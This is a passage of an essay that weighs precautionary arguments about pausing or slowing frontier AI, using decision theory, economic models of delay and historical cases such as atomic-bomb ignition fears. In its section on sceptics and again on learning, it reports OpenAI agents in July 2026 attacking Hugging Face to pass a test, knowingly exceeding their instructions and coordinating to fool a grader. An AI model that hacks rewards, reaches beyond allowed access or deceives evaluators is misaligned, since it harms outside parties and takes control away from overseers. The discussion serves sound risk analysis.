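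For the risk to accumulate, each attempt must also carry a new, independent chance of disaster. Suppose a technology has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being lethal, and that if it is lethal, the first use kills everyone. Later uses then add no risk, and the total stays at 1 in 10,000. Some of the uncertainty about AI is like this, because people disagree about whether the danger exists. However, a more capable model is partly a new technology, so surviving earlier models is only limited reassurance.

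Taleb and colleagues also make a stronger claim. They measure harm by adding up destruction over the time it lasts, and they count extinction as infinite harm because it lasts forever. Infinite harm multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so no finite benefit can outweigh the risk. They conclude that people must treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if the ruin were inevitable.

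If extinction is counted as infinitely bad, a 1 in 10 chance of it and a 1 in a trillion chance have the same expected harm, so the calculation doesn't distinguish a reckless project from a nearly safe one. Holding back also carries some chance of extinction, for example from an asteroid that a more advanced society could have deflected. Both choices then have infinite expected harm, which gives no reason to prefer either. By the same measure, a benefit that lasted forever would also be infinite. The argument from repeated gambles requires only that extinction be far worse than anything the gambles could win.

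### The objection that precaution forbids both acting and not acting

Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that the principle in its strongest form leads "in no directions at all". In that form, it requires regulation of any possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even on speculative evidence and at high cost. It would forbid approving a new drug because the drug might have lethal side effects, and also forbid keeping it off the market because patients might die without it. Applied to AI, it would forbid training a model that might escape human control, and also forbid a delay that might prevent the discovery of a cure.

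The economist Alan Randall replied that this objection tacitly assumes that any risk triggers the principle and that the risks of acting and not acting are about equal. Most versions of the principle cover only severe threats. In the case histories that its defenders cite, including asbestos, failing to regulate did more harm than regulation would have done. Those histories come mainly from a collection of early warnings that turned out to be right, so they are little help in estimating how often warnings are wrong. The philosopher Daniel Steel tried to fill that gap by examining supposed cases of excessive precaution. He found that regulators had often imposed nothing, or something as mild as a warning label on the sweetener saccharin. His finding supports precaution in general, but halting frontier AI development would be a much larger measure than requiring a label.

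Steel adds a test that prevents the paralysis. A precaution is acceptable only if the version of the principle that recommends it does not also forbid it, and regulators should choose the least burdensome of the acceptable precautions. The result depends on how they define the harm. If the harm is human extinction, a one-year pause in training passes the test unless somebody can describe a credible way for the pause to cause extinction. The pause may fail if the harm is large numbers of deaths, because slower medical research could cause those.

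Precaution can also favour either action or inaction, as a case by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson shows. A lake seems to be dying, and scientists disagree over whether adding iron acetate would save it, be unnecessary because the lake will recover anyway, or fail. Hansson counts the death of the lake as −12 and the harm from iron to animals that drink there as −5. The worst result of adding iron is −17, a dead lake and sick animals, while the worst result of doing nothing is −12. Maximin, which picks the option with the least bad worst result, therefore recommends leaving the lake alone. Minimax regret instead compares each option with the best choice in hindsight and picks the one that could fall short by the least. Adding iron could fall short by at most 5 and doing nothing by 7, so this rule recommends adding it. Both rules allow a decision, but people who agree to be careful can still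 disagree about what to do.

Sunstein's objection has little force against Principle 15, which only rules out using scientific uncertainty as a reason to delay protective measures. Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, calls such weak versions sensible. He has also called them trivial, arguing that everyone already follows them, but the history of asbestos suggests otherwise. The objection also fails against his catastrophic-harm version and Gardiner's rule, provided the cautious option does not have an equally terrible worst case. Taleb and colleagues point out that crossing a road is no counterexample to their principle, since one pedestrian's death does not spread to everyone else. That reply fails where inaction also risks ruin, and there they would have to compare the two probabilities. The Wingspread text is the most vulnerable to the objection, because nearly every activity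 poses some threat to health and only the requirement to examine alternatives keeps the text from forbidding them all.

### The objection that precaution is incoherent

In 2006 the philosopher Martin Peterson argued that the precautionary principle, when stated precisely, contradicts other rules that reasonable people accept. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart, 2024) restates two of Peterson's theorems and proves a more general form of each.

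One theorem concerns a rule that ranks options only by their total chance of catastrophe. A lower chance is better, and options with equal chances are equally good. Suppose option X has a 2% chance of killing a thousand people and a 1% chance of killing a million, while option Y has a 1% chance of killing a thousand and a 2% chance of killing a million. Both have a 3% chance of catastrophe, so the rule ranks them equally. But X is plainly better, because the worse catastrophe is less likely. Defenders can avoid this objection by dropping the claim that options with equal chances are equally good, and Stewart acknowledges that some of them would.

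The other theorem is harder to avoid because it concerns a much weaker rule. If two options could lead to equally bad catastrophes, and neither catastrophe is negligibly unlikely, the rule requires rejecting an option that is sufficiently more likely to end in catastrophe. Peterson argues that this conflicts with the common view that a somewhat higher chance of disaster can be worth accepting for a better chance of something very good. Stewart proves that the conflict arises even if a person would accept only one such trade. Some defenders of precaution had replied that Peterson assumes people can compare all outcomes and probabilities, which they cannot do in the cases where precaution matters most. Stewart's proof does not need that assumption.

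The theorem therefore shows that nobody can both follow this precautionary rule without exception and trade off the risk of catastrophe against benefits. It does not determine which of the two to give up. A person could consistently refuse any substantial increase in the chance of human extinction, whatever the benefit, though many would find that position extreme.

Stewart suggests applying both kinds of reasoning in turn. A decision-maker first identifies every set of probabilities that the evidence permits and keeps each option that has the highest expected value under at least one set. From these, the decision-maker then chooses the option whose lowest expected value across those sets is highest.

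Suppose, for illustration, that a training run is worth 10 if it goes well and −1,000 if it ends in catastrophe, and that waiting is worth 0. If the evidence allows any chance of catastrophe between 0.1% and 10%, the run's expected value lies between about 9 and −91. Running is best at the low end of the risk range and waiting is best at the high end, so both options remain, and the precautionary step selects waiting. If better evidence lowers the top of the range to 0.5%, the run is worth at least 4.95 on every permitted estimate, so waiting is eliminated before the precautionary step and the run goes ahead. The procedure therefore restrains the run only as long as the evidence allows a serious chance of catastrophe.

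The philosopher Paul Bartha and his co-authors reverse the order, avoiding catastrophe first and maximising expected value afterwards. This gives Taleb and colleagues most of what they want without assuming that any harm is infinite. The resulting rule can survive Peterson's argument, but only by refusing every trade that noticeably raises the chance of ruin. Gardiner's rule requires giving up less, because it applies only where people care little about further gains. Peterson's theorem does not affect Sunstein's version, which permits trade-offs, or Principle 15, which is not a rule for choosing between options.

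### Tiny probabilities and the freedom to innovate

In the seventeenth century Blaise Pascal argued that even a small chance of infinite happiness in heaven outweighs anything a person gives up on earth by believing in God. The same reasoning can support almost anything. A stranger who threatens to destroy the world unless a passer-by hands over ten pounds is almost certainly lying, but if the end of the world counts as an infinite loss, the passer-by should pay. One can just as easily imagine a second stranger who will destroy the world if the first one gets the money. Peterson once formulated precaution as a rule that excludes every option with a non-zero chance of a sufficiently terrible outcome, which, taken literally, excludes every option.

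The objection that precaution forbids everything is a serious problem for the infinite-harm argument of Taleb and colleagues. They apply the argument only to "genuine" risks, so it depends on how they decide which risks are genuine. They dismiss the Loch Ness monster because even a real one could hurt only people at the lake, but that reasoning can't rule out an imaginary danger to the whole world. Gardiner's rule avoids the problem because it excludes unrealistic threats. Sunstein's avoids it if the loss is finite, since a large loss multiplied by a tiny probability can be small. Principle 15 avoids it because it requires measures to be cost-effective.

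In a 2024 essay, Bengio argues that worrying about AI is not a case of Pascal's wager, because the probabilities are not tiny. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median respondent gave a 5% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. These estimates are only opinions, but even a chance fifty times lower would be 1 in 1,000, which would be alarming in any other industry.

In 2004 Max More, a transhumanist philosopher, proposed the proactionary principle as a rival to the precautionary principle. Transhumanists favour using technology to overcome human limits, and More considers the freedom to innovate critical to humanity. He wants regulators to rely on science rather than public fear, to count the benefits that a restriction would sacrifice, and to match the restriction to the probability and size of the harm. Like other critics of precaution, he draws on history to argue that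 many inventions that made life safer were risky at first and that people learned to use them by trial and error.

Taleb and colleagues agree that progress comes from trial and error, but add that it works because the mistakes are small enough to survive. Nobody can learn from an error that kills everyone. More's principle is therefore persuasive for ordinary AI products, and it exposes a weakness in the Wingspread text, which does not mention lost benefits. It is much less persuasive against versions of the precautionary principle that cover only catastrophes. His demand for proportion is also close to the cost-effectiveness condition that governments wrote into Principle 15.

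### How much evidence makes a threat plausible

Every version of the precautionary argument that survives these objections must separate credible threats from fantasies. The bioethicist David Resnik defends reasonable measures against plausible and serious threats, and he asks for scientific arguments that a threat is plausible. Such an argument might describe a mechanism that fits what scientists already know, or point to a similar case. Plausibility in his sense differs from probability, because people can have good grounds to think something is possible without being able to estimate how likely it is.

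The standard of evidence also depends on which mistake would be worse. A scientist who wrongly announces a link between a chemical and a disease misleads other scientists, so researchers require strong evidence before they accept one. For a regulator, missing a real link is worse. Toxicologists allow for this when they set a safe dose for people, usually by dividing a dose found acceptable in animals by 100. They can do this without believing that people are 100 times more sensitive. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes critics' warning that favouring alarming evidence distorts beliefs over time. The toxicologists' method partly avoids this problem because it makes the limit more cautious without changing the findings.

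Randall combines these considerations in one formula. If there is evidence stronger than E that an activity poses a threat more serious than T, regulators should use a remedy more potent than R. A graver threat justifies acting on weaker evidence, but some minimum is always needed. Otherwise the claim that 5G phone masts will poison everyone, which no credible science supports, would justify dismantling them. Randall would also accept weaker evidence for a remedy that is likely to produce more evidence. On this approach, requiring companies to report incidents needs much less evidence than stopping them from training models, so it makes little sense to ask whether AI risk in general is plausible enough for precaution.

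### The sceptics' alternative

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that its true probability may be zero and that more research could settle the matter. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the question. This is a good argument for research, but a weak one for doing nothing else in the meantime. If the astronomers had been unable to measure the orbit in time, a 2% chance of impact would have justified expensive preparations.

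Narayanan and Kapoor make a stronger argument from how organisations adopt technology. A robot that broke traffic laws because someone had told it to fetch paperclips quickly would fail its early trials, and its makers would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone gave it important work. They accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but regard this as an engineering problem. Defenders can examine a model's internals, and better AI helps them detect deception.

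They also reject the estimates of catastrophic risk. Insurers can price car accidents from past records, and poker players can calculate odds from the rules, but neither method works for AI catastrophe. The estimates are therefore personal judgements, which often differ by orders of magnitude. They argue that a liberal state should not restrict freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Taleb and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from bad estimates, arguing that the less anyone trusts a model of a dangerous system, the wider the range of possible outcomes, and that extra good outcomes cannot compensate for extra chances of ruin. Their argument works only if ruin is a real possibility, which is the point in dispute.

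Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, the capacity of a system to deal with harm. Governments would build early-warning systems, protect whistleblowers, help defenders adopt AI and strengthen institutions such as the free press. These measures would be useful whether or not AI became dangerous. They oppose nonproliferation, which limits who can obtain powerful AI through licences, export controls or bans on publishing model weights. They expect nonproliferation to fail as training becomes cheaper. They also fear that it would leave many applications dependent on a few models, so that one flaw could affect them all.

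Their follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), accepts that precaution is sometimes warranted. It argues that a measure needs stronger justification when it burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal law-making. The US government once tried to restrict encryption software because criminals might use it, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations reversed those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Kapoor and Narayanan also acknowledge that governments have neglected resilience because it requires legislatures and many agencies to work together, which the US federal government does badly.

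Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and was Meta's chief AI scientist, doubts the danger on technical grounds. He holds that language models lack the understanding of the physical world and the ability to plan that human-level intelligence requires. In 2024 he wrote that people should have some idea of how to build a system smarter than a house cat before they hurry to control systems smarter than themselves. He also argues that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, and that engineers will make advanced AI safe by improving it step by step, as they did with jet engines.

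That comparison now looks dated, at least for work on computers, given the programming tasks that models complete. LeCun may still be right that human-level intelligence needs a different design. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 needed only the goal of passing a test, not a humanlike understanding of the world or a wish to dominate. Bengio has long argued that a system with almost any goal can have reason to gain access and avoid interference, because both help it reach that goal. The July incident is a small, real example of that mechanism, which is the kind of support Resnik asks for.

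The failure also counts against the view that early failures lead to prompt correction, because OpenAI did not stop the agents after the warning signs in May. Unlike the paperclip robot, the agents often recognised that they were exceeding their instructions. The failure happened during testing, so the gradual adoption of AI by cautious customers offered no protection. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a forum reply from 2026, suggests that the original essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but the evidence against the essay comes from the July records, not from the reasons for its popularity.

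Hugging Face's recovery is a good example of resilience. It relied partly on a model with published weights, which a strict nonproliferation policy might have kept from the company. This kind of resilience depends on defenders having working systems and enough time, so it is a weaker answer to irreversible harm. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that hardening vital systems in advance also makes such harm less likely. Their objections to nonproliferation mostly concern the spread of existing capabilities. A rule against running powerful new agents without reliable containment would restrict a few developers but let defenders keep their existing tools.

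Under Randall's formula, the evidence of 2026 is strong enough to justify measures that impose little burden and produce more evidence, such as independent investigations of incidents and tighter limits on what agents in training can reach. A long halt to frontier training would need better evidence that uncontrolled agents could do irreversible damage. Short delays fall between the two, and the sceptics partly accept the case for them. Kapoor and Narayanan think that evaluating models before release, if done well, could give defenders more time to prepare for new capabilities.

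## What waiting can teach and what it costs

A delay to frontier training is easier to justify if people will know more by the end of it. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed why this matters for irreversible decisions. Suppose a government is considering flooding a wild valley for a dam. It can still build the dam if it waits a year, but it can't restore the valley after flooding it. If officials expect to learn more about what the dam and the valley are worth, waiting has a benefit that a simple comparison of expected gains and losses leaves out. This benefit, called option value, is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. It can make waiting the better choice even when going ahead has a positive expected value.

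### A worked example

Imagine that a company can build a new AI system now. There is a 95% chance that the system is safe, in which case the world gains 100, and a 5% chance that it is dangerous, in which case the world loses 1,000. The expected value of building is:

0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45

If the only alternative were never to build, the company should go ahead. But it could also wait, which cuts the gain to 90 because the benefits arrive later. If the company learns while waiting whether the system is safe, it builds only a safe one, and waiting is worth 0.95 × 90 = 85.5. If it learns nothing and builds anyway, waiting is worth 85.5 − 50 = 35.5. With a chance q of learning whether the system is safe, waiting is worth 35.5 + 50q, which is more than the 45 from building now only if q is more than 19%.

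Irreversibility matters here because it makes the loss so large. If engineers could repair most of the damage, so that a dangerous system caused a loss of 100 instead of 1,000, building now would be worth 90. That is more than the company could gain by waiting, even if waiting revealed for certain whether the system was dangerous, so it should build now and fix whatever goes wrong.

The example treats the 5% chance of disaster as a fact that people can discover but not change. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that AI development is a roll of "grim cosmic dice", because the odds depend on how carefully people build. This strengthens the case for waiting. If safety work during the delay lowers the chance of disaster from 5% to 4%, waiting is worth 46.4 and is better than building now, even if nobody ever finds out whether this system is safe.

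Waiting has option value only if somebody will act on what it reveals, a warning that *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) repeats from earlier research. In the paper's model of how companies adopt AI, a company that will build regardless of the evidence gets a payoff of 35.5 from waiting, less than it would get by building at once.

Irreversibility can also be a reason not to delay. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) applies similar mathematics to climate policy, where continuing to emit carbon is the irreversible act. Waiting to make expensive cuts can be better if scientists learn fast and the climate changes slowly, but early cuts are better if scientists learn slowly and a tipping point is near. With AI, both building and waiting can cause irreversible losses.

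### Whether anyone learns without building

Most of the dispute over delay is about whether the chance of learning is above or below 19%, which the example leaves open. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) distinguish learning by doing from learning by waiting. People learn by doing when they find out about a technology by scaling it up, which risks an irreversible mistake. They learn by waiting when their understanding improves while the scale stays fixed, which postpones the benefits.

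Amodei thinks that slowing down would teach far more now than it would have in 2023, when an open letter called for a pause. He writes that the question then was "what would you do with the extra time?" Models at the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models a "gold mine" of insight into what goes wrong, and believes that an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. He still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable.

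Some earlier work did prove useful. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper Amodei himself co-wrote in 2016, described "reward hacking", where a system scores well without doing its task. OpenAI's agents did this on a large scale ten years later. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots by asking people which of two short clips looked better, and companies later used the same method to make chatbots follow instructions. Neither project needed a powerful model, and engineers wouldn't have needed one to work on much of what failed in July 2026. They could have worked on the sandboxes and the handling of warnings, for example, in 2023.

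Amodei's point is more convincing for the agents' behaviour. Nobody could have watched a thousand 2023 models organise themselves to fool a grader, and researchers trying to guess what such a group would do might have prepared for the wrong thing. A pause in 2023 would therefore probably have improved containment, testing and law more than the understanding of alignment. It is unclear whether companies and governments would have used the pause for that work.

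Koh and Sanguanmoo also call the 2023 proposal premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and people had learned a great deal from scaling. They wrote this in June 2026, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. The damage there was modest, so their judgment may still hold. But people will always learn more from next year's models than from this year's, so the same reasoning could be used to call restraint premature every year until someone builds a model that nobody can control.

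People also disagree about how much time would be enough. Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, which studies how AI development might unfold, argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that reducing the risk to a very low level would require many years of slowdown. He doubts that researchers are a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a system much more capable than people. He also estimates that one of Amodei's proposals, a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help build its successors, would delay full automation of AI research by only about two months.

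A small trial is a compromise between building and waiting. OECD's *The PP and innovation* imagines a regulator with modern scientific knowledge deciding whether to approve the first steam engine. The regulator might have banned it because of global warming, and so prevented the escape from general poverty that followed. The OECD suggests pilots and periodic reviews instead of a single decision to allow or forbid. Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, a column by the economist Joshua Gans, also recommends more small experiments and making AI adoption easier to reverse. Both proposals depend on trials staying small. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a trial, so the most capable systems need good containment before a trial begins.

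### What the economic models find

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster, at a time no one can predict. The disaster would do damage in proportion to the technology's power, and some sectors would be unable to switch back. For example, schools that depend on language models might be unable to give them up after discovering that the models harm learning.

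Suppose people think there is a 50% chance that a new technology carries a hidden disaster, which would have a 10% chance of appearing each year if it exists. After ten years without a disaster, they should lower that 50% to about 26%. In this model, the best policy is to adopt the technology gradually, starting where it could do the least harm, and to speed up only once a disaster looks unlikely. Companies that bear only part of the damage adopt it too fast. A government can correct this by taxing its use at a different rate in each sector or, less precisely, by keeping it out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

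Acemoglu and Lensman also find that if the damage would be large, then after an initial period a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly. Its greater power would make a disaster worse, and because most of its benefits lie in the future, a short delay loses only a small part of them.

These results depend on the assumption that a disaster becomes apparent just as quickly when few sectors use the technology as when many do. People then learn as much by waiting as by using the technology, which favours delay. If harms appear only through use, a slow start delays learning about them, and faster adoption can be better, especially when people can reverse it. The model also concerns the spread of a technology through the economy, so it has little bearing on a system that escapes while its developer is still testing it.

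Koh and Sanguanmoo allow for both kinds of learning. They consider a company that may know more than the government and gains more from success, or suffers less from failure, than society does. Their solution is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the company can scale the technology in each period, which the government adjusts as evidence comes in. The cap restrains a company that would like to go too fast but lets it go slower, which benefits society if the company has seen a danger that the government has not. They prove that no other policy does better in the worst case, whatever the company knows and however much it likes risk. The proof doesn't determine where the limit should be, and it assumes that a government can measure the scale of the technology and enforce the cap.

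Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, leaves out learning and asks how long people should use a technology that makes them richer but might kill everyone. In his main example, AI raises incomes by 10% a year and carries a 1% chance of human extinction each year. People initially value a year of life at about six times what they consume in a year. Because the 10% gain is ten times the 1% risk, another year of AI is worth having until a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption.

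If each doubling of income adds the same amount to people's wellbeing, people should stop after 40 years. By then incomes are about 55 times higher, and the cumulative chance of extinction is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%. If wellbeing instead levels off as people get rich, then under a standard formula they should stop after four and a half years, when incomes are 57% higher and the chance of extinction is about 4%. The tolerable risk rises again if AI also cures diseases, because people are then accepting one risk of death to reduce another, rather than accepting it for money.

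In Jones's example, the 1% risk never falls, so there is nothing to gain from waiting for AI to become safer. *‘The AI Dilemma’* (Houlden, 2024) extends the example to include safety progress during a pause. Houlden corrected an error in the code in 2025, and in the new version pausing is the better choice in some cases where it was not before.

Other economists find a much greater willingness to pay for safety. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a planner would give up a substantial share of all consumption to remove an extinction risk that looks almost negligible. Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.’s existential risk?*, starts from the Covid pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of its output to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. He concludes that spending at least 1% of output a year on reducing AI risk is justifiable, even if future generations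 count for nothing. These findings directly support safety research, but they support delay only if that research can't succeed without it.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) combines delay and research in one model. Its main figures come from an example by the AI Futures Project, which supposes that at full speed it takes 18 months to get from an AI that automates programming to one that beats top experts at nearly everything, with a 75% chance of an irreversible loss of control along the way. Gan chooses a rate of safety progress that fits the rest of the example. At that rate, a month of research with the usual effort removes 8.3% of all later danger.

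On these figures, a one-year pause near the start lowers the risk from 75% to about 15%, provided the lab moves the computers it used for capability research to safety research. If the lab uses them to serve customers instead, it learns less than a quarter as fast. Slowing down without extra safety work can increase the risk, because each advance is as risky as before and people are exposed to each dangerous model for longer.

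Gan's conclusions depend on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. To bring the final model under the limit he considers, researchers must halve its danger almost six times. At the assumed rate, this would take at least 17 months, even with every computer working on safety. The deadline is 30 months, set to stop a rival from overtaking. If research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can meet both the limit and the deadline.

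Gan's model also helps explain the disagreement over 2023. An early pause does so well in it because Gan assumes that what researchers learn from a weak AI model still protects people from a strong one. A later pause does better only if stronger models make safety research more productive and earlier knowledge goes out of date, which is roughly Amodei's view. The 75% is a judgment too, and is far above the median estimates in surveys of AI researchers. Gan also cites forecasters who put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25%.

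### Stored-up computing power

Chip factories keep running during a pause. Critics of a pause warn of an "overhang", a stock of computing power and better algorithms that developers could use all at once when the pause ended. Progress would then be more abrupt than if nobody had paused, and people would have had less practice living with weaker systems.

By Gan's figures, a lab's computing power quadruples in a year, which doubles the speed of its research. If the lab paused for a year and then put its usual share of computers back on capability research, it would finish in about 11 months the research that would otherwise have taken 18. A 12-month pause would therefore delay the end of the process by only about 5 months, and the most dangerous stretch would go by faster.

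Gan also shows how a lab can use the same growth to reduce risk. After a year of safety research, the lab restarts capability research with one eighth of its computers instead of half. Because it now has four times as many computers, it advances exactly as fast as it would have a year earlier, and it uses the rest for more safety work. In Gan's scenario, this leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe even when safety research is about 30% less productive than he assumes. Customers lose 13% of the value they would have received from AI over five years, including everything they would have received in the first two. The remaining risk is still very high, and the policy works only if somebody limits the lab's capability research after the pause as well as during it.

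A growing stock of chips also makes a long pause harder to sustain. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) estimates that at the start of a pause, a follower would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped. After two years in which both sides comply, the follower would need less than 6 months. An agreement could also limit the supply of chips, and companies barred from training larger models might buy fewer of them, though they would still want chips to serve their customers. The overhang is therefore a good argument against a pause that ends suddenly with no limits afterwards, but a weaker one against a steady slowdown.

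### Lives lost to delay

Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Amodei expects AI to make most major diseases curable within five to ten years. If he is right, each year of delay will lead to many deaths that could have been prevented. Cancer alone kills about 10 million people a year, so if a cure were delayed by six months, about 5 million more people would die of it.

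The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the most thorough argument of this kind in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He points out that about 170,000 people die every day, and that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might cure nearly all disease and reverse ageing. He compares building it to risky surgery for a patient with severe heart disease, rather than to Russian roulette, the comparison people often make. The operation might kill the patient at once, but without it the disease will do so before long.

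His simplest calculation concerns people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. If ageing stopped and everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. If superintelligence has a probability x of killing everyone, building it raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any x below 97%. This result depends heavily on superintelligence curing ageing. If it added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

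The 97% comes from a choice between building now and never building. When Bostrom allows waiting, people should keep waiting as long as another year of safety work saves more people than die that year. If building now has a 20% chance of killing everyone and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best delay is about eight months. If it removes half each year, the best delay is about two and a half years, and if it removes only a hundredth, they should build at once. If the initial risk is 50% and falls by a tenth each year, they should wait nine years, and the chance of killing everyone would still be almost 19% when they built it.

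This model overstates the harm of a short delay. It assumes everybody has the same 2.5% chance of dying each year, which would mean about 205 million deaths a year in a population of 8.2 billion. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or 0.76% of the population. The rate is lower because most deaths are among the old, who are a minority of the population. With 0.76% in his formula, people should wait until the risk has fallen to about 6%, not 19%, before going ahead. Even the 6% figure assumes that deaths almost stop as soon as superintelligence arrives, but new medicines need trials, factories and clinics.

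In later versions, Bostrom supposes that safety research speeds up once the finished system exists, because researchers can study it and use it in their work. He therefore favours moving quickly until then and pausing for some months or a few years before wide use. He also replaces the fixed date with a rule that responds to tests, although the tests he considers are weak, since a system with a 20% chance of catastrophe passes four times out of five.

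Bostrom's late pause comes at the most dangerous moment. By Gan's figures, operating the final model for a month would carry about a 45% chance of catastrophe, even if nobody improved it further. The plan therefore requires containment good enough to make studying the system far safer than using it.

### People alive now and people not yet born

Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist and leaves those of future generations for later work. The forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* adds that other important factors would also affect an overall judgment. Leaving out future generations is a large omission, because extinction would prevent every later life, whereas most future people could still enjoy the benefits after a delay.

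Someone who cared only about the survival of humanity would compare the risk from AI with other risks of extinction and ignore deaths from disease. If those other risks total 1 in 1,000 a year, and safety work again removes a tenth of the AI risk each year, waiting lowers the overall risk of extinction until the AI risk is just below 1%. Starting from 20%, that takes 29 years. At the present rate, about 1.8 billion people would die in the meantime, and superintelligence might have saved many of them.

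Risks other than AI limit how long its development should be delayed. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) argues that delay leaves humanity exposed for longer to dangers such as engineered pathogens, which an aligned superintelligence could reduce. Delay lowers the total risk if AI is the largest part of it, but may otherwise raise it.

Even someone who denies that people who may never exist have a claim on those who do can object to Bostrom's calculation, because existing people care about more than how long they live. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic said that ordinary people also want their children to have a future and the world to go on. Bostrom replied that he does not endorse the narrow view as complete, and that it may be one component of a better view.

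The interests of people alive now also conflict. By Bostrom's reasoning, the old and the sick should want superintelligence sooner than the young and healthy, because they may die before the odds improve. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, wrote at 58 that he feared AI would kill him before he reached 65, and called the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. Unlike a patient who chooses a dangerous operation, a company that builds superintelligence accepts the risk for everyone, including people who would have refused.

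## How small a chance of catastrophe is acceptable

In the 1940s and again in 1999, physicists considered whether an experiment might destroy the Earth. Both times, people disagreed about how small the chance had to be for the work to go ahead. The physicists had a well-tested theory of what might go wrong, which AI researchers lack.

### Igniting the atmosphere

While planning the first atomic bomb, some of its designers worried that the explosion might set fire to the air. Nitrogen makes up most of the atmosphere, and its nuclei release energy when they get hot enough to fuse. If that energy made more nuclei fuse in the surrounding air, the reaction would spread around the world and kill everyone. The physicists had to rely on calculation, because testing a bomb could itself cause the catastrophe.

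Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the calculation in a 1946 report. They compared the energy that fusion would add to a hot region of air with the energy the region would lose as radiation, because the reaction can spread only if the gains are larger. They found that the losses "always overcompensate the gains" (quoted in Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*). Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, finds their argument convincing but notes that it contains no probability of catastrophe and no basis for deriving one. The three physicists did mention a "distant probability" that the reaction could spread in a more complicated way than they had allowed for, and recommended further work.

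In 1959, the novelist Pearl Buck published an account of her interview with Arthur Compton, who had led the bomb project's Metallurgical Laboratory. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* reproduces her account. Compton told her he would have stopped if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, said in 1976 that there had never been any such probability, because ignition was "simply impossible". When Kent asked about the figure in 2000, Bethe suggested through an intermediary that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head".

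Kent thinks Compton probably did state the three-in-a-million limit, since he never corrected Buck. The figure is worthless as an estimate of the risk, but it is the only documented limit anyone on the project set. It was not very strict, since with 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths. AI Impacts suggests that the limit may have been reasonable given what Compton believed was at stake in the war. But Germany surrendered two months before the first test in July 1945, so the fear of a Nazi victory no longer applied.

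### The Brookhaven collider

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory, near New York, was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a machine that smashes gold nuclei together. Press reports suggested that it might destroy the planet. The scenario that physicists examined most closely involved strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter containing strange quarks, which ordinary nuclei lack. Ordinary nuclei repel one another because they all carry a positive charge, but a negatively charged strangelet would pull them in and grow. A disaster would require five things to be true:

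- Stable strange matter exists.
- Some small lumps of it have a negative charge and hold together.
- The collider can make such lumps.
- A lump survives the collisions that slow it down.
- It then fuses with ordinary nuclei and keeps growing until it has consumed the Earth.

Kent reports that physicists generally found the theoretical arguments against the first three convincing. Two groups also looked for evidence that relied less on theory. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have caused similar collisions on the Moon for 4.5 billion years without destroying it. Wit Busza and colleagues used the Moon's survival to calculate an upper bound on the chance of disaster during the collider's ten-year run, which ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 50 billion depending on their assumptions. Arnon Dar and colleagues used the observed rate of exploding stars to get a bound of 2×10⁻⁸, or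 1 in 50 million, which they called "safe and stringent".

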